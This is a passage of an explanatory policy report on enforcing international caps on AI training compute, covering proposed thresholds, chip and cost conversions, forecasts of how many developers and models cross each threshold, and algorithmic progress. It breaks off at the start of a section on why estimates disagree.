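# How the Cost of Enforcing an AI Compute Limit Grows as the Limit Falls

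## What a compute-threshold agreement is and what enforcing it involves

A compute-threshold agreement is an international agreement that limits how much computing power, or "compute", anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In training, a developer makes a model by running huge quantities of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers. Proponents of such agreements want to stop anyone from building a system that could cause a catastrophe, and several are specifically concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such agreement is in force.

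The idea of limiting compute starts from the fact that chips are physical things, "countable, trackable, and inspectable", and that each can perform only a known number of operations per second. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* credits this observation to OpenAI researchers in 2020. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. In 2023 and 2024, some governments also began using compute thresholds to trigger milder legal requirements. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26. Those rules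 require testing and disclosure. Enforcing a treaty that forbids the training run is harder, mostly because developers have a much stronger reason to hide it.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. The law article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. A slow cluster can complete as large a training run as a fast one if it is left running long enough.

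### Why proposals limit training compute

A compute-threshold agreement uses compute as a proxy for capability, which its proposers would rather limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why it does not limit capability directly in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate a run's compute before starting it, so they can avoid exceeding the limit by accident, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards by monitoring the chips. More compute has also generally meant more capable models.

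The last of these reasons is the weakest, as MIRI concedes. With better data or a better algorithm, a smaller training run can produce a stronger model than a larger one. Developers also improve models after the main training run, in post-training. The law article reports that many post-training methods add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few add as much as a twentyfold increase. Narrow systems can take very little compute. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. A threshold written for large language models would therefore not cover a comparably small model designed to find toxins. Aguirre also doubts that a compute limit would prevent dangerous human-level AI "unless it is quite low".

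Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the main trigger should be compute rather than testing models for dangerous abilities, because a test cannot catch a failure nobody has thought of. They would still use tests to adjust the compute limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with fewer resources than before.

The dangerous-capability requirement is the least compute someone would need to build a system the agreement exists to prevent. Nobody knows what it is, so the agreement's drafters have to guess at a legal limit that is safely below it.

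### The limits people have proposed

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement prohibits or regulates an activity. The agreement prohibits training above a strict threshold. Some proposals add a lower, monitored threshold, above which a developer must declare a training run, get it approved and let inspectors watch it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four name a threshold, and the other four deal with verification methods without specifying a number.

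The most restrictive of the four proposals comes from MIRI's own governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training from 10^22 FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The most permissive proposals, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), would both prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when Aguirre wrote.

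| Proposal | Prohibited above | Regulated above | Limits on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Caps on cluster size or on bandwidth between chips, with no figure set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s, regulated above 10^17 |
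| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s, regulated above 10^18 |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of the "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals cite, above which training would face closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict threshold, and since Koopmanschap helped to write both papers, his reading deserves some weight. The figures for *A Narrow Path* also come from Koopmanschap and Barten's table. "Regulated" means monitoring for Scher and colleagues, a licence in *A Narrow Path*, and, in Aguirre's text, a report to a regulator at 10^25 FLOP. The speed limits don't all apply to training. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a finished model and is meant to stop a system from thinking too fast for people to keep up.

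The loosest proposed prohibition has a threshold a thousand times higher than the strictest. The proposals have not moved steadily in one direction. The draft text of the 2023 treaty started its moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and regulation at 10^21. Two years later, *A Narrow Path*, whose first author is Miotti, set its ban a thousand times higher than that moratorium.

### From FLOP to a building

An inspector cannot see 10^25 FLOP. What an inspector can look for is chips, and the conversion from one to the other is a single division:

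chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and never sustain their rated speed, so only useful operations count here. Suppose that an H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP/s, the round number Aguirre uses when he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s. Suppose also that the violator is willing to train for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. One chip then performs about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP over the run. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts, which gives one kilowatt of electricity per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The results below are illustrative and depend on these assumptions.

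| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 129,000 | 130 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,900 | 13 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,290 | 1.3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | 0.13 MW |

A facility in the top row is one of the larger industrial sites in a country. For the bottom row, Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container.

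The same assumption of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 nearly reproduces a figure that MIRI relies on. Sixteen H100s would run at 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and take 62.5 million seconds, or 723 days, to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI gives 730 days. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic when they estimate training costs, and half of an H100's peak is slightly below 10^15 FLOP/s, which would account for the difference. Someone who stayed just within the 16-chip allowance would therefore have to run the chips without interruption for about two years. MIRI calls that unprecedentedly long and thinks someone might notice.

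Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, but they reach the agreement's lower thresholds much sooner. By the same arithmetic, they pass the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so below the 16-chip line the agreement relies on owners to declare their runs honestly. They reach 10^23 FLOP, where the prohibition on post-training begins, in 72 days. Post-training often uses chips less efficiently than the main training run, so this would probably take longer in practice, but still only months. Since the agreement lets people keep existing models, including ones trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, post-training one of these is a more obvious way to cheat with a small cluster than training a new model.

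In this formula, doubling the length of a run halves the number of chips it needs. A violator who can wait a year instead of 90 days needs only 32 H100s for 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's example of a run that would be hard to notice, 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, would last about 12 days. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from permitted activity to a dangerous system, and an enforcer has to worry about both short breakouts with many chips and long ones with few. If the useful speed per chip is half of what the table assumes, every chip count in the table doubles.

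### Three ways for "the threshold" to fall

At least three separate events, each doing different damage, can be described as the threshold falling, but people who write about enforcement treat them as one.

Negotiators can lower the legal limit. All the proposals that discuss revision allow it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit, and point out that the European Commission can already change the figure in the AI Act without full parliamentary approval. When the legal limit drops, runs that used to be lawful become violations, and the agreement has to cover smaller facilities.

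The compute needed to reach a dangerous capability can fall while the treaty text stays the same. The main cause is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. This changes nothing visible at any data centre, but it narrows the gap between the compute the agreement permits and the compute a dangerous system requires. If that gap closes, a developer can build the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent without breaking its rules.

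The third change is that chips get faster and cheaper, so the same number of FLOP costs less and fits in a smaller facility. Aguirre lists this among the drawbacks of his own plan, since a fixed limit on speed would "catch" smaller and smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training methods which need less communication between chips let a violator spread a run over several sites. With this change, the facilities an inspector must find get smaller even though the legal limit and the danger stay the same. Counting in H100-equivalents partly hides this, because the unit measures capacity. In 2030, a thousand H100-equivalents will fit in a smaller room and use less electricity than they do now.

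The effects of better algorithms and faster chips multiply. In a hypothetical case, the legal limit is 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms force negotiators to lower it to 10^24. The smallest facility that can break the rule in 90 days then shrinks from 1,290 H100s to 129. If chips also double in speed, about 64 of the new ones are enough. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss both trends as a falling threshold, which is reasonable for their purpose because either one shrinks the facility a violator needs. The remedies differ, though. Restrictions on research might slow the fall in the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, but they would do nothing about faster chips already on sale.

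### What an enforcer has to do

Koopmanschap and Barten reduce the technical side of enforcing a compute limit to the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate the agreement, that capacity must be under a control regime. The control regime is the set of facilities whose chips the parties have declared, located and placed under monitoring. They derive three tasks from this principle, adapting Scher and colleagues' distinction between monitoring chips in use, tracking new ones and locating existing ones.

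The first task is preventing escape from the control regime. The enforcer knows where the chips in the regime are and has to make sure that nobody uses them for a prohibited run. It can use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, or switch the building off as a last resort. The second task is preventing uncontrolled acquisition. Factories keep making chips, and each new one in scope has to reach a monitored facility without going missing. The third task is detecting hidden capacity, which means chips outside the regime that could together breach the threshold. Most existing chips would enter the regime when states declare them on joining, and detection deals with any that states leave out.

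The tasks depend on one another. If the enforcer tracks every new chip, detection only has to find chips that existed when the agreement began, and those chips age. If tracking misses some new chips, the enforcer has to keep searching indefinitely. If detection fails, even careful monitoring covers only the chips that owners chose to disclose.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they consider only AI accelerators, the specialised data-centre chips, and exclude consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles and commercial resistance. They also acknowledge that their analysis ends when a violation is detected. What happens to the violator after that, and whether the prospect of it would deter anyone, is a separate problem, though the ordinary meaning of "enforcement" includes it.

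### The claim that a lower limit costs more

Koopmanschap and Barten make the central claim that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls and more actors become able to breach the agreement. They don't estimate the cost at any given threshold or how fast it rises. The law article makes a similar point about domestic regulation, where a lower threshold covers more models and burdens regulators as well as developers. MIRI remarks that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, but neither MIRI nor the law article estimates the cost.

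The first step in the claim is that a lower threshold creates more capable actors, meaning states, companies or groups with the chips, money and skill to exceed it, whether or not they want to. The conversion table makes this hard to dispute, since many more organisations can get 129 chips than 12,900. The second step is that more capable actors make enforcement more expensive, but whether they do depends on what the enforcer is paying for. If every accelerator in the world is already in a monitored building, a new capable actor may add little to the cost. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a smaller compute requirement does not by itself weaken the regime, because it monitors each chip individually. If the enforcer has to search for unknown buildings, however, each reduction in the threshold adds many ordinary-looking places to rule out.

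Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the threshold or facility size below which a measure no longer works, however much anyone spends on it. A graph of the measure's cost against the threshold would therefore end at that point. They expect detection to reach its breaking point first, deteriorating sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The cost of enforcement includes more than an inspectorate's budget. That budget, which pays for inspectors, tracking systems, intelligence work and equipment, is the easiest part to count.

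Intrusion is harder to quantify. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips, at least at first. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement opens some routes to authoritarian abuse. Aguirre is less worried, arguing that hard limits would not require "privacy-shattering surveillance" because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. That is plausible at his threshold of 10^27 FLOP, where a violator needs something like 129,000 chips, but much less plausible at 10^24. He also expects a compute cap to become harder to maintain as hardware improves, and perhaps to need tightening.

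Enforcement also prevents some legitimate use of chips. Scher and colleagues list forgone beneficial AI and losses to industry and financial markets among the downsides of their own plan. An enforcer can spend less if it accepts more of these losses. When it cannot tell permitted work from prohibited work, it can always switch the chips off, which takes few staff but loses everything the chips might have done. Better monitoring technology preserves some of that use, so Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips to let more of them run with fewer inspections.

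Enforcement also carries a risk of conflict, which an inspectorate's budget does not account for. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for disrupting a forbidden project. Disrupting a data centre inside another state's borders could start a war.

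## How many actors can cross a threshold of a given height

Nobody keeps a list of the actors capable of crossing a given compute threshold, but researchers do count AI models by the compute used to train them. Those counts are the best starting point for estimating how many times larger the number of capable actors becomes when the threshold drops tenfold. If that multiplier were always three, a drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would produce nine times as many actors. In practice, the multiplier depends on where the drop starts and on whether one counts models, the developers who train them, the owners of the chips or the states where this activity takes place.

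### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of each year up to 2028. Kumar and Manning fitted the forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from a database of notable AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. They left out 2024 because the database takes some months to include new releases.

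Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI work of all kinds. The training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a 2024 forecast by Romeo Dean implied that compute for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the database figure, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They admit that this weighting is subjective.

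They then assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running finished models and to research experiments.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. For every year from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning found that the data roughly fitted a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of that year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. With k equal to 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest account for a tenth of the compute, and the other 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The forecast draws models at random from each tenfold size band until they have used up that band's compute. Kumar and Manning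 ran it 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

Kumar and Manning also had to assume how much of a year's training compute the largest run takes. In 2020, GPT-3 took 46% of the compute used by all the models in the database. In 2022, the largest run took 15%. For the forecast, they let the share vary between 5% and 50%. This share limits how many actors can train at the largest scale. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it takes 5%, twenty could in theory. When Kumar and Manning cut the share from 50% to 5% in a worked example, the number of models in each size band rose from about 5 to 56.

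### What each tenfold drop does to the count

The table below gives the number of models in the database by the end of 2023 and Kumar and Manning's median projections for two later years, with 90% intervals in brackets. All figures are cumulative.

| Threshold | End of 2023, observed | End of 2026, projected | End of 2028, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
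| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 19 | not projected | not projected |
| 10^23 FLOP | 54 | not projected | not projected |

The multiplier is the count at one threshold divided by the count at the next higher threshold. In 2023 it was 4.8 for the drop from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP and 2.8 for the next drop. For the end of 2026 it is 12 and then 3.2, and for the end of 2028 it is 9, then 3, then 2. In all three years, the multiplier is largest for the first tenfold drop below the largest runs and shrinks with each further drop. The very high multipliers at the top are not very reliable, since the 12 comes from dividing by a projected count of two models, with an interval of zero to five.

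The rule for dividing up compute explains most of this pattern. If k is 1, each size band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band contains the same number of models. Each tenfold drop in the threshold therefore adds the same number of models, and the total grows by a smaller factor each time. If each band held ten models from a given year, successive thresholds would capture 10, 20, 30 and 40 of them, and the multipliers would be 2, 1.5 and 1.3. More generally, each band holds 10^(1−k) times as many models as the band above it.

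The multipliers in the table are higher than 2, 1.5 and 1.3 because the counts are cumulative. The largest runs of 2021 were much smaller than those of 2023, so older models accumulate in the lower bands.

How steeply the number of models rises as a threshold falls therefore depends more on the threshold's distance below the largest existing runs than on its absolute height. As the largest runs grow, 10^25 FLOP moves further below them, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds proportionally fewer models, even though the number above each threshold keeps rising. If regulators instead define the threshold relative to the largest model, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models captured a year.

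Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with other assumptions about compute growth, the share of compute going to training and the concentration of compute in the largest run. Their median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 ranged from 67 to 114. The factor by which the count grows when the threshold drops from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP varied much less, from 2.9 to 3.9. The argument about enforcement costs depends on this factor rather than on the count itself.

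### Comparing the forecast with later counts

Kumar and Manning checked their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence that the intervals for later years will hold. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because they chose the method's parameters by looking at the same years.

Models released afterwards provide a better test. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it names 22 more that it believes fall below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends around the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, so a count of 33 about halfway between those dates is very close to their forecast. However, when they wrote in April 2025, they knew that the count had already reached about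 30.

The comparison is less reliable at 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on the list have estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI marks the second as speculative. The median forecast for the end of that year was seven. But eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of these could be above 10^26. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The count of two is therefore so uncertain that dividing 33 by it, to get a multiplier of 16 or 17, would not mean much.

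The list stops in 2025, so it cannot confirm or refute the projections for the end of 2026. A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), offers some support. It projects the cost of the largest run and the number of notable models per year, then distributes those models across sizes according to the historical pattern. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and its conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80. For 2030 it projects over 100 models above 10^27 FLOP and over 200 above 10^26, a multiplier of roughly 2 when both thresholds will be well below the largest runs. However, both forecasts use the same database, so any errors in it would affect both.

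Hardware supply has stayed near the forecast's assumptions. Dean's 3.4-fold growth came from a 2.25-fold annual increase in the computing power of the world's AI chips and a 1.5-fold increase in the share of that power in use. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. This figure doesn't measure how developers divide compute among large and small runs, and a forecast of this kind could still get that division wrong.

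### The models that the database misses

The database that both forecasts use includes only notable models. A model is notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a record on a recognised test, or is of clear historical importance. Almost every model near the frontier meets at least one of these conditions, but an unremarkable model trained for a few hundred thousand dollars usually meets none.

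In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 were notable and had the specific compute estimate a model needs to enter the projections. The projections may therefore be too low by a factor of four or more at two or three tenfold steps below the frontier. The omitted models are also recent. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models in October 2024, including 127 known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 that probably did, which is about a hundred fewer than the total seven months later.

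Because the database is nearly complete for the largest models but has many gaps among smaller ones, it understates how many models each drop in the threshold adds. Kumar and Manning try a partial correction by assuming that smaller models get more of the compute than the database suggests, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. The median for the end of 2028 then rises from 165 to 359 models above 10^25 FLOP, but only from 81 to 113 above 10^26. The multiplier between those thresholds rises from 2 to 3.2 for the end of 2028, and from 3.2 to 5 for the end of 2026. They offer this as an illustration because they have no data for choosing k.

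The broader counts allow a rough check that doesn't depend on notability. In mid-2025, at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP and 33 were above 10^25, so the count grew by a factor of about 3.1 for each tenfold drop in the threshold. If all 22 uncertain models are also above 10^25, that factor falls to 2.4. Because 324 is a minimum, the true increase could be larger than either estimate.

All of these counts omit some of what an agreement would regulate. They leave out models that developers never disclosed, and Kumar and Manning put research experiments in a separate category from training. Epoch AI also counts a model and its post-trained versions as one entry, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by post-training V3. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, so inspectors might have to check each of those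 runs separately.

### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half. Seven of the developers are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (Aramco). Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP leaves two developers on the list, both American.

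Counting developers therefore gives a multiplier of 6 for the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, with the same doubts about the top figure as before. Nobody seems to have counted developers at lower thresholds, but the model counts allow an illustration. There are 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. If their developers averaged 2.75 models each, the same as developers above 10^25, there would be about 118 developers. If each had trained only one, there would be 324. Starting from 12 developers at 10^25, the multiplier would be between 3.1 and 5.2 for each tenfold drop, giving between 37 and 62 developers above 10^24. The true number could be below the lower estimate, because a large laboratory may train many small models.

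The list includes only organisations that have trained such models and said so, so it can miss others that are able to train one. Microsoft has the hardware for training on this scale, so it was one of the companies Epoch AI searched most thoroughly, but none of its models is on the list. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, isn't on it either. Any count of this kind would also miss a government that has never trained a large model but could hire people who have.

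Developers are still the better proxy for skill. The 12 on the list have shown that they can keep a large cluster working together for months and produce a useful model. It is hard to say how scarce that ability will be at 10^24 FLOP, but a run on a hundred or so chips is much easier to engineer than one on a hundred thousand, so skill probably excludes fewer actors as the threshold falls.

### Who owns the chips

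Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than a list of developers would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google owning the most. Several of the most capable developers own very little. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use from cloud companies. Because the largest owners and the leading developers are only partly the same companies, an enforcer who watched only one group would miss capable actors.

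Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 22%, cannot be traced to a named company. Of those, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a category called "other". These figures probably measure computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips, because Epoch AI usually states its ownership estimates in H100-equivalents.

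Chips can be "not traced" without being hidden. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "other" covers every customer outside the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and China. Many of these customers will be ordinary businesses that public data is too coarse to name. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The Chinese category covers both private and state-owned companies based in China.

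The data also has gaps that matter to an enforcer. Epoch AI's Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. The ownership data also doesn't cover where chips are located. American companies may build data centres abroad and Chinese companies may rent capacity outside China, so the home countries of developers and owners are a poor guide to which states host the hardware.

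The size of the "other" category puts an upper limit on the number of actors it could contain. If its 3.36 million H100-equivalents were divided into clusters just big enough for a 90-day run, on the same assumptions as the earlier conversion from FLOP to chips, they would make about 26 clusters capable of 10^27 FLOP, 260 capable of 10^26, 2,600 capable of 10^25 and 26,000 capable of 10^24. These figures are only illustrative, because real owners hold very unequal amounts. But for a fixed stock of chips, the maximum number of actors with enough of them rises exactly tenfold with each tenfold drop in the threshold. The actual number could rise faster over a short range if many owners held clusters of about the same size, but it could not do so for long without reaching the maximum.

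### What a run costs

Money is the most obvious barrier for anyone who doesn't already own chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million at October 2025 rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip. The table scales this figure up in proportion to the size of the run. It also shows the price of buying enough H100s to finish the run in 90 days, based on the $500,000 they cite for 16 chips. Both columns are illustrative and exclude staff, failed attempts and the experiments that come before a large run.

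| Size of run | Cost of renting the chips | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $400 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $40 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | $4 million |

One published case suggests that the scale of the table's prices is about right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates from the model's benchmark scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $36 million at the table's prices.

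The possible buyers in the top row are large technology companies, the best-funded AI developers and governments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a $1 billion run would equal about a tenth of that amount. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. The necessary hardware also exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could complete 10^27 FLOP in about eight days at the useful speed assumed earlier. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of that capacity and would need about 110 days.

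In the bottom row, cost rules out hardly any relevant actors. A university department, a moderately successful start-up, a criminal group or a rich individual could find $1 million, and the sum would be trivial for any government. Buying the chips outright takes $4 million, which is still modest. The cost of a run is also close to the $1 million at which Epoch AI counts a model as notable on cost alone, so public data starts to thin out at about the same level where the number of actors who can pay becomes very large.

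These prices are falling too. Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fall in proportion, a run that cost $1 million in October 2025 would cost about $670,000 a year later.

The remaining barrier at 10^24 FLOP is access to chips. Someone has to sell or rent them, and under an agreement cloud companies would question customers. Nobody has published a count of the organisations that could both pay each of these amounts and get the chips, so we can only estimate the slope for capable actors as a range.

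### The slope, and the count each task needs

For models, the evidence supports a multiplier of roughly 2 to 5 for each tenfold drop in the threshold, as long as the threshold is already well below the largest runs. For developers, the illustration above gives 3 to 5. The maximum number of actors that a fixed stock of chips could support rises tenfold. A multiplier of 3 to 10 is therefore reasonable for capable actors. The lower end would apply if skill and access remain scarce, and the upper end if anyone with enough chips can use them. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would then multiply the number of capable actors by between 9 and 100. The range is wide mostly because actors who have never trained a large model don't appear in any data.

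Inspectors would approve and watch each declared run, so their workload depends on the number of runs more than the number of developers. Most of these runs would fall below the strict threshold, which under Scher and colleagues' agreement means between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Public counts are poor throughout that range. Kumar and Manning's projections cover models at 10^25 FLOP and above, which the agreement would forbid, so they are more useful to the European Union than to the agreement's inspectors.

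Chip owners matter more for tracking new hardware and finding hidden capacity. The five big American companies hold most of the chips and are easy to find, so most of the work is tracking the many smaller buyers. As the threshold falls, more of these buyers own enough chips to reach it. The number of buildings where they could put the chips is a separate problem, and it may grow faster than the number of buyers.

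Deterrence matters only for developers, and the governments behind them, that have some wish to break the rules. Unlike the other counts, the number of states cannot exceed about 200. Four were home to developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Even if that number only tripled with each tenfold drop in the threshold, it would reach 200 within four drops, and if it grew tenfold each time, it would do so within two. An agreement that makes each government answerable for the companies on its territory would therefore have a limited number of parties, however low the threshold went. National authorities would have to handle the growing number of companies, and some of them have far less capacity to inspect anything than the United States or China.

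## Why the threshold has to fall over time

Lowering a threshold tenfold multiplies the number of capable actors by between 3 and 10, so how quickly enforcement gets harder depends on how fast the threshold has to fall. Negotiators decide when to lower the legal limit, but trends outside their control force them to do so. These trends reduce the training compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities. The main one is algorithmic progress, and the others are openly released models and techniques that add capability after the main training run. Better chips change only the facility and budget needed for a given number of FLOP.

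*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that as dangerous training needs less compute, the legal limit has to fall, and small clusters that nobody monitors also become sufficient for such training. Lowering the legal limit does nothing about those clusters. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible if the requirement fell far enough, for example to a single consumer graphics card. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks states could recover from a failure of chip monitoring.

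### How fast the requirement falls

The usual figure for algorithmic progress, threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, the main training run, halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% interval for the yearly fall runs from about 2 to 6, the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, but a later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the language figure with a halving time of nine months for image recognition, so language models don't seem to be a special case.

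Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold a year, with results ranging from 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data, and a best guess of 20-fold for the following year. Ho has since reviewed the literature in an Epoch AI newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and settled on tenfold, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

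| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pretraining, most capable models |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Personal best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 around the best guess of 20 | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025, including post-training |

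The agreement among some figures near the bottom of this range is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month halving time alongside a rate of about fourfold a year, which is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate that other researchers derived from prices, which concerns the cost of running finished models.

### Why the estimates disagree

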